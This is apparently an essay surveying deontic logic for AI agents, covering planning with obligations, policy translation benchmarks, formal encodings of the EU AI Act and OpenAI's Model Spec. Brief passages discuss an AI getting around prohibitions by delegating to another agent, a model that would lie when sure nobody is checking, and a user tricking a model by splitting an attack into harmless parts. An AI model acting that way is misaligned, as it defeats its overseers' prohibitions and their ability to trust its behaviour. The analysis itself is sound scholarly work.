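Enforcing a rule by making violations impossible can also be a mistake, because it allows only the exceptions that somebody thought of in advance. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish constraints, which agents can't break, from norms, which they can break and answer for afterwards. In one example, a robot guide dog refuses an order to cross the road because a car is running the red light. They propose a monitor that would sort deliberate violations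 into four types: direct disobedience, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling. The monitor would waive the penalty for a justified exception and record civil disobedience as a sign that the rule may need reform.

### AOPL: obligations in planning

An agent that plans ahead can take duties into account from the start. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, do this with the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008. In AOPL, permission and obligation are predicates of actions. For an elementary action *e*, one can write permitted(*e*), obl(*e*) and obl(¬*e*), where the last means that the agent must not do *e*. Conditions can mention any fact about the world. The rule about pedestrians, for example, is

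obl(stop(L)) **if** pedestrians_are_crossing(L)

where L is a location. The predicates accept neither "or" nor other obligations, so Ross's conclusion and nested duties are both ungrammatical. A rule can be strict or can hold "normally", and a normal rule can have priority over another.

AOPL does not connect its predicates *permitted* and *obl*. A policy can therefore imply both obl(*e*) and ¬permitted(*e*), requiring and prohibiting the same action, without formal contradiction. Tummala and Inclezan consider this undesirable and show how to add rules that make ¬permitted(*e*) and obl(¬*e*) equivalent.

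They also add penalties to the language. The planner adds penalty points whenever a plan includes an action that is not permitted, includes one that the agent must not do, or leaves out one that it must do. Since the planner chooses the whole sequence of actions, it can deal with omissions as easily as with forbidden actions. The gate can't, because it receives only the calls that the agent makes.

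One test of this approach used a self-driving car in a small simulated town. In an emergency, the planner minimizes time first and penalties second. Otherwise, it minimizes penalties first and time second. For one trip, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points, while the ordinary plan took 67 units and incurred none. Rules that protect pedestrians and school buses hold even in emergencies. In one scenario, an earlier planner drove through a crossing with people on it, and the new one stopped.

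But in the new plan, the vehicle reaches that crossing at 85 miles per hour, where the limit is 25, and then stops. The plan fulfills the obligation because the model treats *stop* as a single step with no braking distance. The rule is meant to bring about a state in which nobody gets hit, but the planner has no information about how stopping does that.

Duties with deadlines are also awkward to express. The agent loses points at every step where the duty holds and it does not take the required action, so obl(notify) with no condition would penalize it from the first step without a notice. To give the agent a day to send the notice, the designer would have to write a condition that becomes true only when the day is nearly over.

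Planning with penalties took under half a second in a simpler test about moving between rooms. In the town test, it took 3.6 to 18.6 seconds. The earlier planner took less than two seconds in the town, but it did not try to find good speeds.

### A state in the place of an action

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use the penalties to explain an agent's decisions. They contrast AOPL with the tradition von Wright began, which they describe as largely static and not directly executable. Their program draws up work schedules for nurses. If a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has February 3 off, the program rules out that day off, solves the problem again, and reports which rules the new schedule breaks. Here, the new schedule breaks the rule that Zelda's first day off each week should be a Saturday.

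Nine of 12 readers said this explanation made sense at once, and nine said the same of a second one, though five wanted more information about the second. According to the second explanation, all possible schedules would violate policies, but the program could not establish this because it stopped after five seconds, before finishing its search.

One of the rules prohibits understaffing a shift. In AOPL it becomes ¬permitted(staffing(C, D, S)) if C, the number of nurses on shift S of day D, is below the minimum. Merhout and Inclezan call staffing an action, but the agent never performs it. The program finds it by counting the nurses it has already assigned. The number of nurses on a shift is a state, and it meets the restriction to actions because they label it an action. The rule still works, since the solver only has to check whether the forbidden number occurs in the schedule.

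### PolicyKG and the university's rules

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, put no such restriction on their notation. PolicyKG uses a language model to translate an institution's policies into first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some" and predicates, with O, P and F in front of formulas. It then converts the formulas into tests on the institution's records. Two of its translations are:

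- "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester": ∀x(Student(x) → O(payFee(x)))
- "Students may reside off-campus from the second semester": ∀x(Student(x) → P(offCampus(x)))

Paying a fee is an action and being off campus is a state, but the grammar treats them alike. Omitting the times is a bigger problem. The first formula leaves out "before each semester", so a student needs only one payment on record to pass the test. The test also doesn't check who paid, so a student complies even if a parent or sponsor made the recorded payment. For tuition fees, that is presumably what the university wants.

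PolicyKG uses the axioms of SDL, which allow Ross's inference. This causes no problems because the program turns each formula into a separate test and never derives one duty from another.

Kaewsawee and colleagues applied it to five policy documents of the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. In 1,663 sentences they found 443 rules: 308 obligations, 75 permissions and 60 prohibitions. They then checked whether any rule needed higher-order logic, in which one can generalize about properties or about rules themselves. A program searched for six patterns that would suggest this need, and the first author read the 92 rules that the language model had failed to turn into formulas. Neither check found a case. If the checks missed nothing, probably fewer than 0.67 percent of rules of this kind need higher-order logic.

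That result concerns how much logic the rules need, and it doesn't show whether what they require is always an action. Nobody sorted the 443 rules into those that require an agent to do something and those that require a state of affairs to hold. Sorting them would be a good way to start measuring how many of an institution's rules the restriction excludes.

The language model, Mistral 7B, correctly classified 86.9 percent of the rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. A much simpler statistical model, trained on the university's own rules, reached 90.3 percent. Mistral classified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. On a set of 200 lease clauses, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.81 to 0.37. Leases often grant permission with the words "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign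 of obligation. This error would do the same harm in AOPL, because it changes the operator but not the complement.

### How well language models apply rules

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) is a larger test, with 6,232 questions about US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and facts into a program in the logic language Prolog and run it to get the answer. These are the best results on the hardest questions, with F1 scored from 0 to 100.

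| Questions | Number | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax | 35 | 44.4% correct | o3, writing a program |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 90.8% correct | o3, writing a program after seeing examples |
| Yes-or-no questions on tax | 30 | F1 of 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering directly |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | F1 of 71.5 | GPT-5.1, answering directly |
| Housing law | 78 | F1 of 46.8 | GPT-5.1, writing a program after seeing examples |

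Formal translation helped with baggage fees and housing law, but several models did better on the yes-or-no tax questions without it. Many of the programs ran without errors but gave wrong answers, so an error-free run does not show that the translation is correct. The margins of error are wide, about 16 points either way for the best tax score.

In *DAR* (June 2026), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues gave models the statute as a file to search with ordinary commands, instead of including all of it in the question. The software that lets a model run these commands is called a harness. The table shows the share of the 35 tax calculations that models got right with and without a harness called Terminus-KIRA, which is also designed to stop models from submitting unfinished work.

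| Model | Directly | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0% | 11.4% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that harnesses help frontier models and hurt open ones. The largest Qwen model is an exception, since it is open and has the highest score in the table. Slowness may also explain some of the decline in the smaller models, because open models ran out of time in about a quarter of their trials with this harness, and these trials counted as wrong.

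The details of a test can affect scores as much as the harness does. When GPT-5.1 answered the hard tax questions directly, it scored 15.9 percent in the April paper and 54.3 percent in the June one. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so these scores no longer measure the best agents.

In both papers, a model has to work out how rules apply to someone else's case. An agent could do this correctly, for example by calculating a tax bill, and still fail to meet its own obligations, such as notifying the CISO.

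### The missing comparison

None of these tests compares a notation restricted to actions with an unrestricted one. DeonticBench compares Prolog programs with direct answers, and the work on harnesses compares ways of reading a statute. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, test logical inference more directly, using five models and 640 problems about inferences such as the one from "obligatory" to "permitted". The best model, GPT-4o, got 84 percent right, or 97 percent after seeing examples. The models tended to accept Ross's inference, which the test marks as invalid. But Ozeki and colleagues write both "It is obligatory that A" and "One must do A" as OA, so their results can't show whether the distinction matters.

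No published experiment appears to make the comparison. The closest is in *PolicyKG*, which tested the effect of restricting a language model's vocabulary. Choosing its own words, the model used the official term for only one of 15 rules from the EU's data protection law. When it had to choose from a fixed list, it did so for 11. When it saw only the ten most relevant terms for each rule, it did so for nine, which is not significantly worse. An agent's list of tools could serve as a fixed list in the same way, and a translator that had to choose from it could not invent an action the agent is unable to perform. However, that benefit would come from having a list rather than from limiting the list to actions, and PolicyKG's list also contains properties and classes.

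A direct test would have the same model translate the same policies into both notations, then compare the resulting verdicts with those of people who know what the policies are for. The most useful test sentences would be like "Every host must have a current backup." The translator can copy that sentence almost word for word into an unrestricted notation, but has to decide who must make the backup when using a restricted one. The test would show how often the translator finds the answer in the policy and how often it makes one up.

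## The EU AI Act and other rules written in prose

A rule that every host must have a current backup doesn't specify who must make the backup. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, contains a similar rule about whole AI systems. Article 8(1) reads, "High-risk AI systems shall comply with the requirements established in this section." It describes what a system must be like but doesn't mention who must make it so.

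Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, read the Act several times to find what a logic would need to express it. They found obligations, prohibitions and permissions, contrary-to-duty obligations, duties of particular agents, agents' beliefs, references to time, exceptions and vague terms, often several in one sentence. The Act uses "shall" for obligations and "may" or "is empowered to" for permissions. "Is empowered to" is a doubtful sign of permission, though, because it may confer a legal power instead. Someone who tries to use a legal power they lack usually just fails to change anything, whereas acting without permission is wrong.

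Lawniczak and Benzmüller don't report how often the Act names an agent. Of the ten sentences they quote as examples, eight assign something to a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name), an importer or a public authority. The other two are Article 8(1), which concerns systems, and Article 5(1), which concerns practices. Since they chose the examples themselves, the ratio may not hold for the whole Act.

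### Three provisions in two notations

Under Article 20(1), providers who have reason to think that a system they have marketed breaks the rules must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Article 5(1) bans placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service or using them, such as systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The formulas below apply to every agent a and every system s, and O_a and F_a mean "obligatory for a" and "forbidden for a".

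| Article | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 8(1) | HighRisk(s) → O Complies(s) | (HighRisk(s) & Provider(a, s)) → O_a[a: Complies(s)] |
| 20(1) | (Provider(a, s) & Suspects(a, s)) → O Corrected(s) | (Provider(a, s) & Suspects(a, s)) → O_a(conform(s) ⊔ withdraw(s) ⊔ disable(s) ⊔ recall(s)) |
| 5(1) | Manipulative(s) → O¬InUse(s) | Manipulative(s) → (F_a market(s) & F_a launch(s) & F_a use(s)) |

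Article 8 changes the most. The restricted formula needs an agent, a relation between that agent and the system, and "sees to it that", and the article contains none of these. Article 9, in the same section of the Act, makes providers responsible for the risk management system, so it would be strange to hold the product responsible for it. Yet the quickest way to supply an agent would be to use Article 8's grammatical subject and write O_s[s: Complies(s)], which makes the system responsible for its own compliance. The restriction allows this formula, since it has an agent and an agency operator.

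The Act itself names a better agent in Article 16(a), which requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the requirements. This is almost exactly the restricted formula in the table. Under Article 23(1), importers must also carry out certain checks to ensure that a system conforms before they place it on the market. So one requirement on the system corresponds to at least two duties, which fall on different agents at different times. A translator who read only Article 8 and guessed "the provider" would correctly identify one of these agents but miss the importer.

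"Ensure" also raises the same problem with guarantees as the robot with the unreliable latch. If a customer can alter a system after buying it, the provider may have no way today to guarantee that the system will comply next year. On any reading that requires ability, the provider's duty for next year then lapses, which the lawmakers presumably didn't intend.

One could instead drop the obligation from Article 8 and treat the article as part of a definition. "Complies" would then be a technical term that Articles 16, 20 and 23 use when they assign duties. This satisfies the restriction, and an inspector could still record that a system doesn't comply. The two versions differ when no agent is left to blame, for example when the provider has gone bankrupt and its system, still running in a hospital, fails to meet the requirements. Under the unrestricted formula, this is a violation, but under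 the restricted version it is only a fact about the system until some other article gives the hospital or an authority a duty to act.

Article 20 already names an agent and what the agent must do, so applying the restriction requires no guesswork. However, only the provider can fulfil the restricted duty. If an importer repairs the system first, Corrected(s) is true, but the provider has still not fulfilled that duty. Both formulas also omit "as appropriate", so the restricted one permits the provider to choose any of the four remedies, even when only a recall would protect anyone.

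Article 5 names no agent either, but the restriction is easy to satisfy here because everyone can have the duty, as with most prohibitions. Every company can refrain from selling a manipulative system without getting in another's way. But if everyone had a positive duty to make a backup, the host would end up with far too many backups.

### What the published code says

Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded parts of the Act in higher-order logic, representing each deontic formula as a function from possible worlds to truth values. This lets them analyze obligations with the ordinary tools of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, including Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs, and Nitpick, which searches for small models. The rules are consistent if Nitpick finds a model in which they are all true, and an inference is invalid if it finds one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

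Their encoding of Article 5 follows the English closely. The Act uses the words "shall be prohibited", and the code has rules of the form

conditions(s) → O Prohibited(s)

which mean that if s meets the conditions, it ought to be that s is prohibited. The complement is a legal status. Read literally, the formula makes a demand on lawmakers, who met it by passing the Act, and a company that sold the system would violate nothing. A comment in the code suggests that the predicate stands for marketing, launching or using the system, but then the formula makes those acts obligatory.

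Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out that "shall" in a law sometimes creates a status instead of imposing a duty, but they consider their encoding adequate, and it passed its tests. The tests checked that the prover could derive O Prohibited(s) when the conditions held, and that the derivation failed when one was missing. They didn't check whether selling the system would count as a violation.

The restriction would have caught this mistake, because a translator who had to put an action after O would have looked for one, and Article 5 names three. The restriction would not have caught two other mistakes. The code bans social scoring only when public authorities use the system, although the text quoted beside it contains no such limit. The code also bans manipulative systems only when their *purpose* is to distort behavior, whereas the Act covers systems with either that objective or that effect.

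The encoding of Article 20 has a different problem. To fit Chisholm's four-sentence pattern, it makes the duty depend on whether the system fails to comply, instead of whether the provider suspects that it fails. The formula therefore leaves out the Act's duty on a provider who wrongly suspects a compliant system, and adds a duty for a provider who has no reason to suspect a faulty system. The first case also shows that the duty is not always contrary-to-duty, because it can arise when nobody has broken a rule. Adding a belief operator, such as the one in DCEC, would help only partly, since a provider can have reason to suspect something without believing it.

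Chisholm's pattern also includes a rule about what must not happen if the first duty is met. Lawniczak and Benzmüller's version is that the provider of a compliant system must not take corrective action. They note that "need not" may be closer to the Act, which seems right, since a provider may surely recall a compliant system out of caution.

In the code, the duty after a failure is to inform the competent authority, but the predicate for informing takes only the system as an argument, not the person who informs. The prover correctly derives that informing is obligatory for a non-compliant system, and Nitpick confirms that a duty to kill everyone does not follow. Nitpick checks this because Lawniczak's master's thesis, *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025), also encodes the example in SDL, where the prover derives a contradiction, from which any duty follows. But the derived duty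 does not identify the provider, whom the Act names as the agent. The unrestricted notation made it easy to leave the provider out.

The same thing happens in a paraphrase of Article 36(4). A notified body is an organization that checks whether AI systems conform to the Act, and a notifying authority supervises it. If the body no longer meets the requirements for notified bodies, the authority must investigate without delay. In the paraphrase, which was prepared for formalization, the duty is that "further investigations are started", with no mention of the authority. The omission matters more than usual here because the body that failed is not the agent that must act.

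### Putting the agent on the operator

Lawniczak and Benzmüller also tried to represent agents explicitly, starting with a temporal deontic stit logic by van Berkel and Lyon. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms in the new encoding, and nothing refuted the rest, but Nitpick could not find a model. Lawniczak and Benzmüller suspect that the logic has only infinite models. If they are right, these tools can't confirm that a set of articles is consistent by finding a small model, though the logic itself would not be defective.

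They then added agents in two ways to a dyadic deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which handles contrary-to-duty obligations.

| | A separate operator for each type of agent | One operator with the agent as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Form | O_provider p | O(a, p) |
| Can it pick out the provider of a particular system? | No | Yes |
| Contrary-to-duty obligations | No problems | Difficult |
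| Largest model found | Two worlds | One world |

A model with only one world is a poor test of a law, because nothing in it could have happened differently, so every duty is certain to be either kept or broken.

The version that runs well is seriously limited because it treats "provider" as a single generic agent. Article 16(a) requires providers to ensure that *their* systems comply. If two companies sell systems and one system fails, a formula with O_provider does not specify which company has to correct it. The second version does specify the company, but the tools handle it badly. This trade-off applies to these two encodings and the available software, and Lawniczak and Benzmüller leave open whether a simpler version would do better.

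Neither version enforces the restriction, since both operators accept any sentence as p. Both versions include a "sees to it that" operator, but its only axiom is that whatever an agent sees to is true. The axiom doesn't require the agent to have made any difference, so the operator has much less content than Belnap's or Horty's.

An obligation operator that accepts any sentence has an advantage for some articles. Article 16(c) requires providers to "have a quality management system in place". This is a condition, and a company that bought a business with a working system may meet it without doing anything. The requirement resembles McNamara's obligations to be a certain way, although Lawniczak and Benzmüller treat it as a duty about what a provider ought to do. O(a, a has a quality management system) expresses it directly, whereas the restricted version, O_a[a: a has a quality management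 system], adds a requirement to act that isn't in the article.

### Fairness as a property of a system

Some requirements are harder to turn into actions because no single action breaks them. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, describes a deontic temporal logic by Priya and Rao, which combines obligation, permission and prohibition with operators for time. Priya and Rao use it to specify fairness and explainability as properties of a whole system.

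A simple fairness requirement for a program that decides on loans could be written this way, with □ meaning "always":

O□(any two applicants with the same finances get the same decision)

Suppose the program refuses Ana in March and approves Ben, whose finances are the same, in June. Together, these decisions break the requirement. But neither decision is forbidden in itself, so a list of forbidden action types would not rule out either one.

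A conditional duty comes closer: if the program has refused an applicant with the same finances, it ought to refuse this one. Here "ought" applies to an action, and the earlier decision is a circumstance, in Castañeda's sense. But if refusing Ana was a mistake, this rule requires the program to repeat it with Ben. Under the original requirement, the lender could instead approve Ben and then reconsider Ana, provided that a decision doesn't count until it is final.

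The stit form keeps the original content and adds an agent, as in O_lender[lender: □(same finances, same decision)]. It requires the lender to guarantee that content, which a lender using an unpredictable program can't do. Verification could make the guarantee possible, because a lender can give it by using only a program that someone has proved to be fair.

A model checker, such as the program that tested the self-driving car's runs, would test only the part after □ and would not use the lender's name. The name matters if the check fails and somebody has to decide whether the lender, the developer or the supplier of the data is at fault. Putting the lender into the formula settles that question before anyone has looked at the evidence.

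An explainability requirement can concern a sequence of events, for instance that an explanation eventually follows every refusal. Restricting obligations to agents' actions does little harm here, since "explain the refusal" is an ordinary action. But "eventually" sets no deadline. The explanation could always come later, so no finite record can show a violation.

Other work combines the two kinds of rule. According to *Formal Raising*, Ghosh and Smith classify a system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then use temporal logic and model checking to examine the resulting behavior. This lets a designer restrict deontic operators to actions and still check properties that depend on more than one action.

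### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Since October 29, 2026, it has had five main headings: be faithful to human intent, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

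Most of the Spec's directions are for one agent, which the new edition calls GPT, so the translator rarely has to work out who has a duty. The complements vary much more than the agents do.

| Direction | What it concerns | Can the restriction express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invent a death in the family to escape an airline fee | Named action | Yes |
| Stop working when someone with authority orders it | Named action | Yes |
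| Don't impose large, unexpected burdens on the user without permission | Outcome | Yes, with "sees to it that" |
| Humanity should be in control of how AI is used | Outcome | Only after someone chooses an agent |
| Be honest | Disposition | Only in part, as duties to act honestly |
| Remain correctable | Disposition | Only in part, as duties to cooperate |

The first direction comes from an example reported in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Clubic, 2026). A user asks GPT to get a $150 change fee canceled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. GPT may not make up a bereavement. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee. Making up a bereavement, admitting failure and asking about payment are all actions GPT could take, and a rule could name each of them.

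In another of Clubic's examples, GPT proposes a $4,000 limit before booking a business trip and must then stay within it, even if going over would serve the user better. As with fairness, the rule is about the whole series of bookings, though it looks like a rule about actions. It doesn't forbid any type of booking. A $900 hotel is allowed if $2,000 has already been spent, but not if $3,500 has. A policy engine that records earlier calls could still enforce the rule.

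The rule about burdens is part of a principle on side effects. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new edition of the Model Spec with the previous one, GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden users more than their request implies, or that harm others beyond what social norms allow. The act-name form is unsuitable because nobody could list every action with such an effect. The stit form is better, but it covers only burdens that GPT's choice makes certain, and most side effects are risks.

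Delegation creates a similar gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a new instruction that GPT should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. If GPT is forbidden to delete a log and asks another agent to delete it, GPT has not performed the forbidden action. It hasn't seen to the deletion either, in the strict stit sense, if the other agent was free to refuse. A designer would need to ban asking as well. Asking is an action, so the ban can be expressed under the restriction, but only if someone thinks to include it.

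### Principles without an agent

The sentence about humanity's control is one of the Spec's red-line principles, which apply to every use of OpenAI's models. The wording comes from an earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), but Mowshowitz reports that these principles haven't changed. Another red-line principle is that OpenAI's models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms". At least three agents could bear that duty. It could require users not to use the models in this way, GPT to refuse, or OpenAI to prevent it.

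OpenAI introduces the list as principles it is committed to upholding, so the text best supports the third reading. The choice of reading matters when a user tricks GPT into helping with an attack by splitting the task into harmless-looking parts. GPT may have had no way to know, in which case it would not have broken a duty to refuse what it recognizes as harmful, but OpenAI would still have failed to prevent the harm. The unrestricted sentence implies in either case that something happened that should not have.

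### Correction and inaction

A new principle in the 2026 edition requires GPT to support human oversight. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or shut down a model, and it must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. If GPT notices signs of dangerous behavior, it should report them through a legitimate channel if one exists. OpenAI put the principle at the "root" level, which no developer or user can override.

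These duties concern actions, so the restriction allows them all. They fit less well with the 2025 edition's rule that the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That edition described root-level instructions as mostly prohibitions, which a model can usually obey by doing nothing. But a model that does nothing breaks a duty to report. It then matters whether "inaction" means refusing the user's task or literally doing nothing, as it did when the ghost walked into Pac-Man.

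### Honesty and care

Mowshowitz describes the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character. The details largely support this description. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. A translator could turn most of this into duties to act. "Attending to the circumstances of those affected" would be harder to translate because it concerns how a model thinks before it acts.

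But "be honest" requires more than a series of honest statements. Suppose a model would lie whenever it was sure nobody was checking, but it has always suspected that somebody was. The model isn't honest, even though it has never lied and so has kept every duty not to lie.

One rule in the Spec addresses part of this problem. GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI's reason is that people can measure a model's safety accurately only if it behaves the same way in training, testing and use. The restriction can handle this rule without an action called "treating as real", because the translator can keep "this is a test" out of the conditions of GPT's duties.

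A formula that expresses the disposition itself would have to cover conversations that never take place, as in "in every possible conversation, GPT does not lie". That is a property of the system, like the fairness of the loan program. GPT can choose what to say in the present conversation, but it can't now choose what it would say in all the others. Its training largely determines that, so a restricted version would more naturally have OpenAI as its agent: OpenAI ought to see to it that GPT is honest. The step from Article 8 to Article 16 is the same, from what a system must be like to what its provider must do. This version suits OpenAI's use of the Spec as a training target, which OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully meet. It suits the Spec's other use, as instructions to the model, less well, because an order to OpenAI gives GPT nothing to follow.
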